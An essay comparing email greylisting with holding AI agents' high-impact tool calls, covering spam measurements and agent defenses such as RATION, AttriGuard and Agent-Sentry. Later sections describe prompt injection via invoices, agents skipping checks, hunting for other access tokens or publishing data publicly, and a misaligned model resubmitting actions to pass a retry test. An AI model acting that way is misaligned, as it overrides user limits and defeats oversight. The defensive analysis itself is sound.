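# Greylisting and Held Execution for High-Impact AI Agent Actions

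## How email greylisting works and what it means to hold an agent's action

Greylisting is a defence against spam. A mail server that uses it temporarily refuses a message from a sender it has no record of, and accepts the message if the sender tries again later. Ordinary mail servers try again because email standards require it, but much spam software moves on to the next address. Greylisting therefore blocks a good deal of spam and delays most legitimate mail only briefly.

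AI agents raise a partly similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model. With the right tools, an agent can send a payment, delete a folder of records or post a public message, and the person it works for may not find out in time whether the action was a good idea. One remedy is to hold the action, which means storing it unexecuted until a further check clears it. Many systems already do this, but no known experiment has applied greylisting to agents by name, so any lessons from email greylisting about holding actions must come from comparing the two mechanisms.

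### How a mail server treats an unknown sender

Email travels between machines under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending machine, called the client, issues one command at a time, and the receiving machine, called the server, answers each with a three-digit code. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) defines the code's main meaning by its first digit. A code that begins with 2 (2xx) means success. A 4xx code means that the server did not accept the command but the problem is temporary, and the client should try again. A 5xx code is a permanent refusal, and the client should not repeat the same request. In doubtful cases, the rule of thumb is that a failure is temporary if the identical command could succeed later with nothing changed at either end. The 2008 text was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the technical standards for email.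 In spring 2026, a replacement was still waiting for publication, according to the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*.

A client that receives a 4xx code keeps the message in its own queue. It should generally wait at least 30 minutes before retrying and keep trying for four or five days. These rules exist because servers crash and disks fill up. Greylisting uses them for another purpose, by sending the "temporary trouble" code when the server is working normally.

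*Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), published by the IETF as RFC 6647, gives the fullest account of the procedure. To deliver a message, a client identifies itself, gives the return address, names a recipient and then transmits the text. Once the client has named a recipient, the server has the client's network (IP) address, the return address and the recipient's address, which together form a tuple. The server looks up the tuple in a database. If it is not there, the server stores it with the current time and answers with a temporary failure, usually code 450. If the client tries again with the same tuple within a permitted window, the server accepts the message. Under the recommended settings, it then accepts all further mail from that IP address, regardless of sender or recipient.

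The server usually has little information about a message when it refuses it, because it does so before receiving any of the text. This keeps the method's resource use low. Some servers wait for the text and include a digest of it in the tuple, but Kucherawy and Crocker say this takes substantially more resources and is not typical.

The default window for a retry runs from one minute to 24 hours after the first attempt. The server should keep its record of an address for at least a week after the last traffic from it. Suppose a timber merchant has moved its email to a new machine, which tries at 09:00 on Monday to deliver an invoice to a building firm's accounts office. The firm's server finds no matching tuple, so it stores the new one with the time 09:00 and returns a 450. It will accept a retry between 09:01 on Monday and 09:00 on Tuesday. The merchant's machine tries again at 09:30 with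 the same three details. The server finds the matching tuple, which is 30 minutes old and therefore within the window, and accepts the message.

At 11:15 somebody else at the merchant writes to the firm's site manager. The sender and recipient are new to the server but the IP address is not, so the server accepts the message immediately. If no more mail comes from that IP address, the server keeps its record until at least 11:15 on the following Monday. Once the server has deleted the record, the merchant's next message will get a 450, as the first one did.

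If the sender retries at 09:00:20, before the window opens, the server refuses again. If the first retry comes at 10:00 on Tuesday, an hour after the window closes, the server treats it as a new message and restarts the clock. A spam program that tries once at 09:00 and never retries leaves only a record that will expire.

The procedure can also fail with legitimate senders, mostly because the tuple identifies them poorly. A large company may send its first attempt from one machine and its retry from another, so the receiving server treats the retry as coming from a new sender. The same can happen if the receiving firm runs two servers that do not share a database, because the retry may reach the server that has no record of the first attempt. Kucherawy and Crocker recommend a shared database for the second problem, and for the first they allow servers to treat a block of neighbouring IP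 addresses as one. They also recommend a manual list of exempt senders for legitimate machines that retry badly or never. Mail from an exempt address bypasses greylisting, however, and attackers can look for ways to exploit this.

The description above uses "greylisting" in what Kucherawy and Crocker call the narrow sense, an SMTP temporary failure. They also define it broadly as "any degradation of service for an unknown or suspect source" over minutes or a few hours. A server can meet the broad definition without sending a 4xx code. The distinction matters outside email because an agent's payment system has no SMTP codes but can still handle an unfamiliar request more slowly.

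### Where the idea came from

The broad idea is the older one. Kucherawy and Crocker trace greylisting to two early sources. The earlier is SAUCE, a program by Ian Jackson that sat between the internet and a site's ordinary mail software. Jackson (2001), in *SAUCE (paranoid anti-spam mailserver) 0.7.7 BETA released*, listed among its tactics a delay on mail from previously unknown sources, in the hope that a spammer would meanwhile write to a bait address or lose the account. SAUCE blacklisted any source that wrote to a bait address, since no honest correspondent would have reason to do so. The announcement of the first public release, *SAUCE (paranoid anti-spam mailserver) 0.5.0 ALPHA released* (1999), had already described the delay in the same words.

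Jackson's stated reason for the delay is that it gives the spammer time to write to the bait address, or the spammer's internet provider time to close the account. This reason doesn't depend on whether the sender retries, so the delay can be useful even if a spammer and an honest sender behave identically towards the server.

Evan Harris made the retry central to the method, which he announced under its present name on 20 June 2003. *The Next Step in Fighting Spam* explains the name as a cross between blacklisting (refusing known bad senders) and whitelisting (accepting known good ones), with the list mostly maintained automatically. Harris called the tuple a "triplet" and gave one basic rule: if the server has never seen the triplet before, refuse it for a certain period with a temporary failure. Spam programs that never retried would fail this test without anyone having to read their messages.

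A reader who commented on Harris's announcement pointed to earlier discussions of a similar idea, "tempfailing", on an IETF mailing list about spam. On that list Yakov (2003), in *New proposal for spam blocking*, replied to Harris within the day, also recalling an earlier proposal, and objected that the method depends on spammers not retrying, which "may very well change very quickly." Harris had expected spammers to adapt, which was one reason for the default delay of a full hour. Once spammers began to retry, Harris argued, a longer wait would give other blocking methods time to act. Jackson's reason for waiting is therefore a secondary defence in Harris's design. Kucherawy and Crocker also mention the theory that a spam source will appear on a shared blocklist by the time it retries, though server logs discussed on CircleID give that theory little support.

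The settings have varied considerably. An undated how-to, *Greylisting*, repeats Harris's original values, while OpenBSD's *Greylisting*, a short description by the operating system's developers, gives a different set.

| Settings | Retry accepted after | Retry accepted until | Sender remembered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, as restated in *Greylisting* | 1 hour | 4 hours | at least a month |
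| OpenBSD | 30 minutes | 4 hours | about 30 days |
| Kucherawy and Crocker | 1 minute | 24 hours | at least a week |

These numbers affect when the timber merchant's invoice arrives. Klensin suggests two attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours, so a machine might try at 09:00, 09:30 and 11:30. The invoice would arrive at 09:30 under the 2012 defaults, but at 11:30 under Harris's one-hour delay, because the 09:30 attempt comes too soon. A machine that retries only every six hours, as the how-to reports of some internet providers, would miss Harris's four-hour limit each time and be treated as a new sender until it gave up. Harris chose a one-month memory so that monthly billing statements would not be delayed every time. If the server's memory lasts only a week, every invoice from a merchant who writes once a month will be delayed.

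### Agents, tool calls and holds

When an agent moves money or deletes a file, its language model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result. A hold lengthens the gap between request and execution, which is normally too short to notice. The software stores the proposed action instead of executing it immediately, and the hold lasts until a person or program releases or cancels the action, or until it expires.

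The second check is the verification that decides whether a held action runs. A person, a program with fixed rules, or another model can do it. By default, a held action doesn't run without approval, but some systems instead use a cancellation window, a fixed wait after which the action runs unless someone stops it. A payment in a cancellation window goes out even if nobody reviews it. A system may also keep allow rules, standing permissions that let matching actions run without a new check. A greylisting server's record of an IP address that has retried successfully serves a similar purpose.

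SMTP's 3xx reply codes resemble a hold more closely than its 4xx codes do. A 3xx code means that the server has accepted the command but the action is, in Klensin's phrase, "being held in abeyance, pending receipt of further information." After a greylisting refusal, the server has only a tuple and a time, while the message stays in the sender's queue. A system that holds an agent's action has the details of that action, such as the payee, amount and account number, and can examine them while it waits.

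Such a pause is useful because agents make mistakes, as people do, and because outsiders can steer them. An agent reads emails, documents and web pages as it works, and a language model does not reliably distinguish this material from its instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content the agent will read, to redirect it from its user's task.

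Suppose the building firm has an agent handle its invoices. The agent reads the accounts inbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order and pays through a tool connected to the firm's bank. The timber merchant's invoice for €18,400 arrived at 09:30. The amount and order number are correct, but the invoice asks for payment into a bank account the firm has never paid before. At 09:32 the agent proposes a tool call that would send the money to the new account.

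The merchant may have changed banks. A thief who has been reading the merchant's email may have copied a real invoice and altered the account number. Or the visible invoice may be genuine and show the old account, while the file contains hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to pay a different one. The agent would make the same tool call in each case. The email passed greylisting, but that shows only that the sending machine queues and retries mail, which is no evidence about who owns a bank account.

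Letting the payment through to a thief would be a miss, meaning a harmful action that the system failed to stop, while blocking a genuine payment would be a false alarm. Both errors occur in greylisting. Spam gets through when a spammer's program retries, and genuine mail is lost when a legitimate sender's machine doesn't. How much harm an error does depends partly on reversibility, meaning how far its effects can be undone or compensated for afterwards. The firm can delete a spam message in a second, but it may never recover €18,400 from a stranger's account. Delay can also do harm, and Kucherawy and Crocker single out financial mail as a case where operators should think carefully before imposing it. If the firm pays late, the merchant may charge interest or withhold the timber.

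The firm could hold the payment for a second check of the new account, but it is harder to say whether the wait would do what greylisting does. A literal copy of the email procedure would answer the agent at 09:32 with "try again later" and pay if the agent made the same request at 10:02. In email, that second attempt is itself the evidence, but it may not be evidence of anything here. If it isn't, the half hour would be only as useful as the checking somebody did in it.

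## Why greylisting stops spam

A retry can be evidence about a sender only if legitimate senders and spammers react differently to a temporary refusal. Kucherawy and Crocker report that much spam software never retries, because spammers care about volume rather than any particular message. By this explanation, greylisting works by testing the sender's software, and the delay itself has little value.

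The other explanation is that the delay allows time for a new spam source to appear on a blocklist, a published list of IP addresses that have recently sent spam. The server can then refuse the retry because the source is listed.

The two explanations predict different results. If greylisting works because spam software doesn't retry, a short delay should stop about as much spam as a long one, and most of the senders it stops should never come back. If it works because the delay gives blocklists time to add the sender, longer delays should stop more spam, and many senders should come back after they have been listed.

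### Who came back to one mail server

John Levine, a consultant who runs a small mail server, could test this with the server's logs. In the second part of CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works* (2011), he sorted the 10,616 IP addresses that the server greylisted in one week.

| What the sender did | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never retried | 3,803 | 35.8% |
| Retried too soon | 3,345 | 31.5% |
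| Retried properly and sent one message | 1,183 | 11.1% |
| Retried properly and sent more messages | 1,635 | 15.4% |
| Was on a blocklist when it returned | 561 | 5.3% |
| Retried properly, but was on a blocklist later | 89 | 0.8% |

Greylisting kept out the senders in the first two rows, about two thirds of the total. Those in the second row did retry, but within a minute of their first attempt. Levine's server ignored such early retries because some spam software sends several messages a few seconds apart, and a server that accepted any second attempt would have let them in. The one-minute wait therefore helps somewhat, but only by making the retry test stricter.

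The 5.3% is an upper limit on what the blocklists added, because Levine's logs did not record whether a listed sender had retried the refused message or sent a different one. Without the blocklist, the server would have accepted a retry, but it would have greylisted a different message anyway. In spot checks, Levine found addresses that the server had greylisted repeatedly before any blocklist included them, which suggests that the messages were different. The 89 addresses in the last row were generally added to a blocklist hours or days later, too late for any reasonable greylisting delay to help. Levine concluded that greylisting works "almost entirely because spamware doesn't retry".

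Brett Watson, commenting under the post, objected that Levine had given no retry times. If most of the successful retries came five minutes after the first attempt, it would be no surprise that the blocklists had not caught up. The objection is fair, because a log from a server with a one-minute minimum delay can't show what an hour's wait would have achieved. Levine's point about hours or days only partly answers it, because that point relies on addresses that came back with more mail. The 1,183 senders that delivered only one message could have been on a blocklist twenty minutes later, and the log would not show it.

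The log also covers only one server for one week, and the proportions change over time. The first part of Levine's *Greylisting Still Works* compared a week with a full year. About half of the greylisted hosts never retried during the week, compared with about two thirds over the year. Levine attributed the difference to the shutdown of several botnets (networks of infected computers that send spam on command), whose software evidently had not retried. How well greylisting works therefore depends partly on which botnets are running.

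Levine still held to the first explanation a decade later. In *Status of Greylisting (i'd wish MessageID were part of SMTP prologue)*, Levine (2022) advised anyone who wanted the blocklist effect to accept the mail into a queue, wait half an hour and check the lists again before delivering it. That would be a hold rather than greylisting, since the server would keep the message.

### Spam programs in a laboratory

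Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016) ran a more controlled test in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They infected a virtual Windows machine with real spam-sending malware and redirected all its mail to a second virtual machine, which ran the greylisting program Postgrey. Their 11 malware samples came from the families that the security company Symantec held responsible for 93% of botnet spam in 2014. They ran each sample three times, with greylisting delays of 5 seconds, 5 minutes and 6 hours.

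Greylisting stopped every message from two of the families, Cutwail and Darkmailer. The spam never left the laboratory, so nobody outside could have put the infected machine on a blocklist. These programs failed because they did not retry, which directly supports the first explanation.

All six samples of the third family, Kelihos, retried and got through. Even with a 5-second delay, Kelihos waited at least 300 seconds, Postgrey's default delay, before retrying. With the six-hour delay, it retried in bursts after roughly 5 to 10 minutes, 83 minutes and 22 to 25 hours, and eventually delivered its messages.

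Pagani and colleagues checked whether these were really retries, since a new spam campaign to the same recipients would match the same tuple and could pass as a retry of the old one. They left a few recipient addresses unprotected, saw the same message arriving there throughout, and concluded that Kelihos was running a single campaign.

None of the settings compared earlier would have stopped Kelihos by timing alone. Its first burst falls inside Kucherawy and Crocker's window, and its burst at 83 minutes falls inside both Harris's and OpenBSD's. The machine might have been added to a blocklist in the meantime, but the experiment ran in a sealed laboratory, so it couldn't test this second explanation for Kelihos, the only family for which it could have mattered.

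Greylisting stops spam from Cutwail and Darkmailer, which Pagani and colleagues say account for "over 43%" of the world's spam. Their table of malware families supports this figure. Cutwail sent 46.90% of botnet spam and the two versions of Darkmailer sent 7.21% and 2.58%, for a total of 56.69%. Botnets sent 76% of all spam, so the two families sent 43.1% of it. The paper also states that greylisting keeps "over 50%" of spam out of users' inboxes, but this is true only of botnet spam. Both figures assume that a handful of samples can represent each family (Darkmailer had one per version). Pagani and colleagues defend this assumption by citing Symantec's report that programs in a family share their mailing code.

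### Harris's 97% and the spammers' response

These results are well below what Harris promised in 2003. The announcement on the technology site Slashdot credited greylisting with "better than 97% effectiveness in blocking spam", and Harris told the IETF's anti-spam list that the method was "resistant to spammer adaptation". Readers of the list had doubts within hours. Scott Nelson thought 97% seemed high but planned to test it. Vernon Schryver wrote that others who had tried the idea reported significantly lower, though still worthwhile, numbers. He added that the big corporate spammers already ran proper mail software that retransmits. Harris wanted to leave those senders to blocklists and legislation.

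In Nelson's test, 515 of 1,102 delivery attempts succeeded, most of them near the end of the trial, and Nelson wondered whether some spammers had already adapted. Harris (2003), in *Some more data points*, replied that a single spammer with real mail software had probably distorted a small sample. Harris also preferred to count unique tuples, because one message can produce several attempts. Nelson proposed comparing the spam reaching protected addresses with the spam reaching a control group. Harris liked the idea but warned that spam varies so much that the comparison would need very large groups.

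Other early reports were closer to Nelson's result than to Harris's. A 2005 OpenBSD slide, *Effectiveness of Greylisting*, reported 50 to 65% fewer mail sessions at sites including the University of Alberta. In July 2006, the user vonbrand commented under *Killing That Spam With Postgrey And Postfix (HowtoForge)* (2006) that greylisting had cut spam sharply at first, but that bulk spammers had since begun resending their messages after a short interval and the volume was "almost back to normal".

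The prediction that spammers would adapt was correct, though Kelihos shows only that some had done so by 2015. Others had not, Levine said in 2022, because a retry requires a program to remember what it has sent and keep a queue, while spammers have plenty of addresses and would rather send more spam. Steffen Nurpmeso, who was writing a greylisting program, replied in the same thread that this was true of most bots but that more intelligent ones existed. Nurpmeso also described a simpler method, in which a bot keeps no record of refused messages and sends nearly everything again after the delay. The server matches the tuple and treats the second message as a retry.

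Evading greylisting is therefore not hard. Greylisting seems to have survived because spammers gain little by evading it, as long as enough other servers accept mail on the first attempt. This is an inference from Levine's account, and nobody appears to have measured what a spammer would earn by retrying.

### Measurements since 2020

The figures from 2003 to 2015 reflect the botnets and mail software of their time. The best recent measurement is in *Not that Simple* by Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022). They registered 50 expired domains and kept the roughly one quarter that still received spam several times a week. During 2021 they pointed these domains at differently configured mail servers in a weekly rotation, and measured the unrestricted volume before and after.

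Each domain served as its own control, which is close to the control group Nelson wanted. Greylisting reduced the spam by 36.9%. The abstract rounds this up to "roughly half", which the results do not support. The comparison is still across different weeks, so Harris's warning about fluctuating volumes applies, although the second baseline offers some protection.

The study also found that requiring an encrypted connection was more effective than greylisting. It cut spam by more than 65%, but servers that required it refused mail from about a tenth of ordinary providers. Pagani and colleagues had found something similar with nolisting, in which a domain lists a machine that doesn't work as its first mail server and a working one as its second. A proper sender tries the second machine, but Kelihos only tried the first. Spam software leaves out various things that a full mail system does, including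 retrying delivery.

John Levine posted new figures in January 2022. The server had recently greylisted 21,238 hosts, of which 12,745 had retried and 8,770 had not. (These add up to 277 more than the total.) Spot checks showed that the roughly 40% that did not retry were almost all spambots. It is hard to say whether that share has fallen since 2011, because Levine did not say how the new count treated senders that retried too soon.

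More recent numbers are informal. Foster (2025), in *Gerylisting effectiveness?*, asked users of the SmarterMail server software for data. Sabatino Traini replied that, on average as of August 2025, greylisting blocked about 4,444 of 9,842 emails, or 45%. Traini believed that mail from Microsoft, Google and other large providers bypassed the check and was not counted. The figures do not show how many blocked emails were spam.

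| Source | Data from | What the figure counts | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2003 | Spam in Harris's own tests | over 97% |
| Nelson, quoted by Harris | 2003 | Delivery attempts | 53% |
| OpenBSD | 2005 | Mail sessions | 50–65% |
| Levine, on CircleID | 2011 | Unfamiliar IP addresses | 67% |
| Pagani and colleagues | 2014–2015 | All spam, estimated from malware families | 43% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2021 | Messages to spam-collecting domains | 37% |
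| John Levine | 2022 | Unfamiliar hosts | about 40% |
| Traini, answering Foster | 2025 | Emails subject to greylisting | 45% |

The figures don't form a trend, because they count different things. In a count of addresses, a botnet that sends one message from each of a thousand machines far outweighs a commercial spammer with one busy server. Most of the operators also couldn't confirm what they had stopped, because their servers refused the mail before its text arrived. Kucherawy and Crocker suggest switching greylisting off for a while, classifying all the mail that arrives, and logging which messages greylisting would have refused. Still, no figure after 2003 comes near 97%, and the recent ones lie between roughly a third and a half.

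There is less recent evidence on the blocklist explanation. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, services that relay traffic through household internet connections. Receiving servers rejected 76% of the messages, and blocklists accounted for 30% of the failed deliveries, so blocklists stop a good deal of spam. But they did not need greylisting to delay the messages, and the spammers could quickly move to a new address with a better reputation. Waiting for a blocklist to add an address helps little if the spammer abandons that address within minutes.

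Switching addresses quickly can also defeat the spammer, because greylisting treats a retry from a new address as a first attempt. In 2003 Harris told the mailing list where Yakov had posted that a user had observed that blocklists and greylisting complement each other. Blocklists are weak against new addresses, and greylisting is weak against repeated spam from an old one.

### What the delay costs legitimate mail

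A greylisting server sets the minimum delay, but the actual delay depends on when the sender tries again. Pagani and colleagues examined four months of logs from a computer science department in Milan whose server used a five-minute threshold. Only half of the greylisted messages that got through arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than 50 minutes. The logs contained only times, so some of the slow messages may have been spam.

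To make sure the senders were legitimate, researchers opened accounts at ten large webmail providers and sent a message from each to a greylisting server with a six-hour delay and no exemptions. Eight of the messages arrived. AOL stopped retrying after 32 minutes, and the Chinese provider QQ stopped after about three hours and 25 minutes. Five of the ten providers, including Gmail, changed IP address between attempts, so the server treated some retries as new.

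The six-hour delay was deliberately extreme, but ordinary settings could also have blocked AOL's message. Harris's one-hour delay would have lost it, and OpenBSD's 30-minute delay would have admitted only the last attempt, with a minute and a half to spare. Pagani and colleagues recommended a very short delay because malware that retries gets through long ones anyway. Kucherawy and Crocker had also thought a longer minimum was unlikely to bring any additional benefit.

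Mail is probably lost less often now. Holzbauer and colleagues found that only 4 of 436 ordinary providers failed to retry, and that all 13 large providers they tested retried. But they recruited many participants through mailing lists for network operators, whose servers may be better run than most. Delays also become less common as a server's record of known senders grows.

But even a first delay is too long for some messages. One operator who answered Foster had stopped using greylisting because banks and other secure sites email login codes, some of which expire after three minutes. Traini had switched it off for a few clients, such as travel agencies that receive one-time codes for airline tickets. A bank's server that retries after five minutes passes the retry test, but a three-minute code has expired by then.

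## Which parts of greylisting carry over to AI agents

Levine found from server logs that greylisting works mainly because much spam software never retries. It could work the same way on agents only if each part had a counterpart that did the same job. Nobody appears to have proposed greylisting for agents under that name, so the matches in this table are analogies.

| In email | For an agent | Does it carry over? |
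|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender | The agent | Poorly: the firm knows its agent, but not always the target |
| Tuple | Agent, tool and target | Yes, if it includes the target |
| Temporary failure | "Pending" reply | Yes, if the reply is unambiguous |
| Retry | Resubmission of the tool call | No |
| Remembered sender | Allow rule | Only if the rule is narrow |

### The sender and the tuple

Greylisting delays email from unfamiliar senders. Kucherawy and Crocker advise against using it on authenticated clients, which have already proved their identity, for instance by logging in. The building firm's invoice agent is such a client because the firm installed it and connected it to the bank, so under the email rule its payments would go through without delay. When the agent asks at 09:32 to send €18,400 to an account the firm has never paid, only the account is unfamiliar.

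A system could still restrict the agent itself after odd behaviour. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for reporting an agent's status, includes the states "sandboxed" (working with reduced permissions), "quarantined" (isolated after anomalous behaviour, such as a suspected prompt injection) and "under-review" (suspended until a person or program investigates). This fits the broad definition of greylisting as worse service for a suspect source. But quarantining the invoice agent over one strange account number would also stop its payments to every familiar supplier, so it makes more sense to hold only the suspect payment.

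The tuple would then consist of the agent, the tool and the target, in this case the invoice agent, the payment tool and the account number. Without the target, one approved payment would make every later payment look familiar. But almost every invoice would look new if the tuple contained every detail of the call, even the amount and the reference text. Kucherawy and Crocker warn of the same problem in email, where any change to a message between attempts can make the retry count as a new message if the server includes a digest of the text in its tuple.

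### The "try again later" reply

Such changes are rare in email, because a mail server normally resends the message it has queued. Agents respond to failure in more varied ways. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injected faults into the tools of several agent frameworks and recorded how the agents responded. In one framework, agents most commonly switched to a different tool, while in two others they tended to finish without another call. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it often included a guess that the parameters were wrong, and the agent then either resent the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. A strict retry test would fail many of these agents, although they had done nothing wrong.

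An error message can also provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's programming agent, describes one case. When the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automatic check blocked it.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two ordinary web errors, code 404 (the page does not exist) and code 429 (the client has sent too many requests). Code 429 is the web's nearest equivalent to greylisting's 450. With no defence in place, agents behaved unsafely, for example by probing addresses the user had not asked for, in 83.3% of runs after a 404 and 11.1% after a 429. These percentages are rough, because they could come from as few as 12 and 18 runs respectively.

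An unclear reply can also lead to duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried after an ambiguous failure often repeated actions that had already succeeded. If the invoice agent took "pending" for an error and submitted the payment again, the firm could pay twice, for a total of €36,800. The reply should state that the system has stored the action and that the agent need not resend it. It should also include an identifier so the agent can check on that payment later without creating a second one.

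### What a retry is evidence of

Even in email, a retry is weak evidence of good faith. In measurements by Holzbauer and colleagues, about 99% of ordinary providers retried, but greylisting still let through about 63% of spam, so a retry is only about 1.6 times as likely from a legitimate sender as from a spammer. A failure to retry is about 40 times as likely from a spammer (37% against 0.9%). These ratios are rough, because one percentage counts providers and the other counts messages, but they suggest that a failure to retry is much more informative than a retry.

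Giving up is much weaker evidence against an agent than against a mail sender, since harmless agents often give up too. Retrying is also weak evidence in an agent's favor, because it takes equally little effort whether the agent is right, mistaken or hijacked. A spammer who wants to retry has to keep a queue or send everything twice, but an agent only has to make another tool call, and the details of the last one are usually still in its context (the text the model is working from).

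Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a misaligned model (one that pursues a goal of its own). A bare retry would mean something different in each case.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other access tokens. A retry test would count this persistence in the agent's favour, even though it was part of the problem in both cases.

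Anthropic's system tells the agent why an action was denied and lets it try a safer approach, but stops the agent and brings in a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) goes further and recommends that a system remember each denied action and refuse every later call that would have the same effect.

An agent may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. "Try again later" does not tell the agent who uses the resource, so it has no new reason to change its plan. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked the tool calls of fairly small models against written company rules in simulated customer-service tasks. In one version of the test, a blocked agent learned only that its call had not run. Agents sometimes repeated the forbidden call, and a system that allowed second attempts would have executed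 it. When agents were told which rule they had broken and given a hint about what to do, they repeated forbidden calls less often and corrected 48 actions instead of 34.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) comes closest to testing a bare retry. Its system, JevAct, checks calls that would change a customer's records and returns suspect ones to the agent with an explanation. The paper compares this with a placebo that returned every record-changing call once without checking it. On 50 simulated airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% with no check, 50% with the placebo and 72% with the real checks. That was a single trial, but a repeat with three runs per task gave similar results. The share of tasks solved in all three runs was 26% with no check, 28% with an automatic second look and 40% with the real checks.

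The result was different for another model, gpt-oss-120b. An unconditional second look raised its share from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did. Some models evidently correct themselves when given another chance, so a pause can help even when it gives the agent no new information. But the benefit comes from the calls that the agent changes or drops. If the agent resubmits the same call, the system still cannot determine whether the call is right.

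### Hijacked and misaligned agents

Neither of those experiments involved an attacker. In a prompt injection, the planted instructions are usually still in the agent's context when it tries again, and the attacker can add a sentence telling the agent to resubmit anything that comes back as pending, which is much less work than running a mail queue.

RATION, Du and colleagues' defense against prompt injection, is the nearest existing design to greylisting. It uses earlier harmless runs of similar tasks to estimate how many tool calls such a task normally takes, how many of them change data or contact a third party, and how much text the model processes. It sets a threshold for each quantity at the 95th percentile of those runs. When a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and multiplies the threshold by 1.5. For example, if the threshold is four data-changing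 calls, RATION holds the fifth and raises the threshold to six. The agent can then propose the fifth call again, and the call will run unless it breaks a firm rule, such as a user's limit on who may receive an email.

RATION therefore interrupts unusual behaviour once and then allows it, much as a greylisting server does. Du and colleagues found that adding this step to the system's other controls cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended test tasks, from 5.9% to 1.4%, but also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom tasks of another benchmark, DTap, attack success stayed at 6.4% and task completion rose slightly. The limits taken from the user's request reduced attack success much more, from 53.7% to 9.1% on AgentDyn and from 42.3% to 14.7% on the telecom tasks. A hijacked agent sometimes drops the planted task when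 asked to reconsider, but most of the protection came from checking what the call would do.

Repeating an action can be good evidence if something changes between the two attempts. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the agent's proposed action with the actions of a "shadow" run to check whether the action follows from the user's request or from outside content. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate from 62.5% to 2.5% on the AgentDojo benchmark, but only from 38.7% to 26.6% on DTap. The method is specific to prompt injection. AttriGuard instructs its judge to treat any action that also occurs in the shadow run as harmless, so a mistake the agent makes in both runs would pass.

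A misaligned model would have the clearest motive to retry. If it worked out that the system releases any action submitted twice, it could submit every action twice. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, although it tests each model it releases for misalignment. A retry test alone would add nothing to that testing, because a model with harmful goals can pass it as easily as any other model.

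### Remembering what is familiar

After one good retry, a greylisting server accepts all further mail from the same IP address. This is reasonable because the retry is evidence about the software on that machine, which is unlikely to change by the next day. Kucherawy and Crocker make the records expire partly because an address may change owners. An agent can, in effect, come under someone else's control between two tool calls. If the invoice agent handles forty genuine invoices on Monday, that record does not protect against a malicious one it opens on Tuesday morning.

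Remembering the target is usually better. If the firm has paid an account every month for three years, the account probably still belongs to the same supplier, whatever the agent has just read. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to greylisting's tuple, an allowlist of triplets, each made up of a tool, an argument and a value. For the invoice agent, one triplet might be the payment tool, the argument "recipient account" and the timber merchant's old account number. The system collects triplets from earlier harmless runs, but only for arguments whose values come from a limited or slowly changing set, such as recipients, accounts, credentials and files. It excludes message texts and web addresses because they are different nearly every time.

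The allowlist is the second of three checks. First, a classifier examines the sequence of tool calls and the origin of each argument, then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to the allowlist. The allowlist clears the call if its values are familiar and come from a trusted source. A language model checks any remaining calls against the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal tested one version with a trained classifier and one with simple rules.

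| Version and test data | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, new benchmark | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Rules, new benchmark | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Trained classifier, existing benchmarks | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Rules, existing benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Rules, existing benchmarks, fitted and tested on the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row. They overstate how well the system would do on new tasks, because it had already seen every run in the test. On runs it had not seen, the rules version stopped 12.9% of harmless runs instead of 4.9%. The existing benchmarks supplied only 126 harmless runs, which were too few to train the classifier well.

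The results support using the three checks together, but none of the figures measures how well the allowlist, a memory of familiar values, would work alone. On the new benchmark, the allowlist settled only 0.8% of decisions in the version with the trained classifier and 15% in the version with rules.

Sequeira and Iqbal also give an example in which a familiar address can be misleading. In one set of office tasks, the user sometimes wants to email lily.white@gmail.com, and sometimes an attacker wants the agent to email that address. A list of addresses alone would either let the attack through or block the genuine messages. Agent-Sentry also checks where the agent got the address. If it came from content that outsiders can write, the call goes to the judge, which finds no request to email anyone and blocks the call.

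The timber merchant's invoice would be a harder case. The new account number is not on the allowlist and comes from an outside document, so the payment would reach the judge if the classifier was unsure. The judge checks for commands where ordinary content belongs, such as "use this account instead" at the end of a bill, but an account number in its usual place on an invoice contains no command. The memory would correctly mark the account as new, but the judge would have no independent information about who owns it. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the method will not reliably stop a fake invoice that looks like a real one.

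### How allow rules widen

Agent-Sentry builds its memory from recorded runs, but in most working systems people write the allow rules and tend to make them broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters, programs that run code in languages such as Python. Interpreter rules are almost as broad as allowing any shell command, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere.

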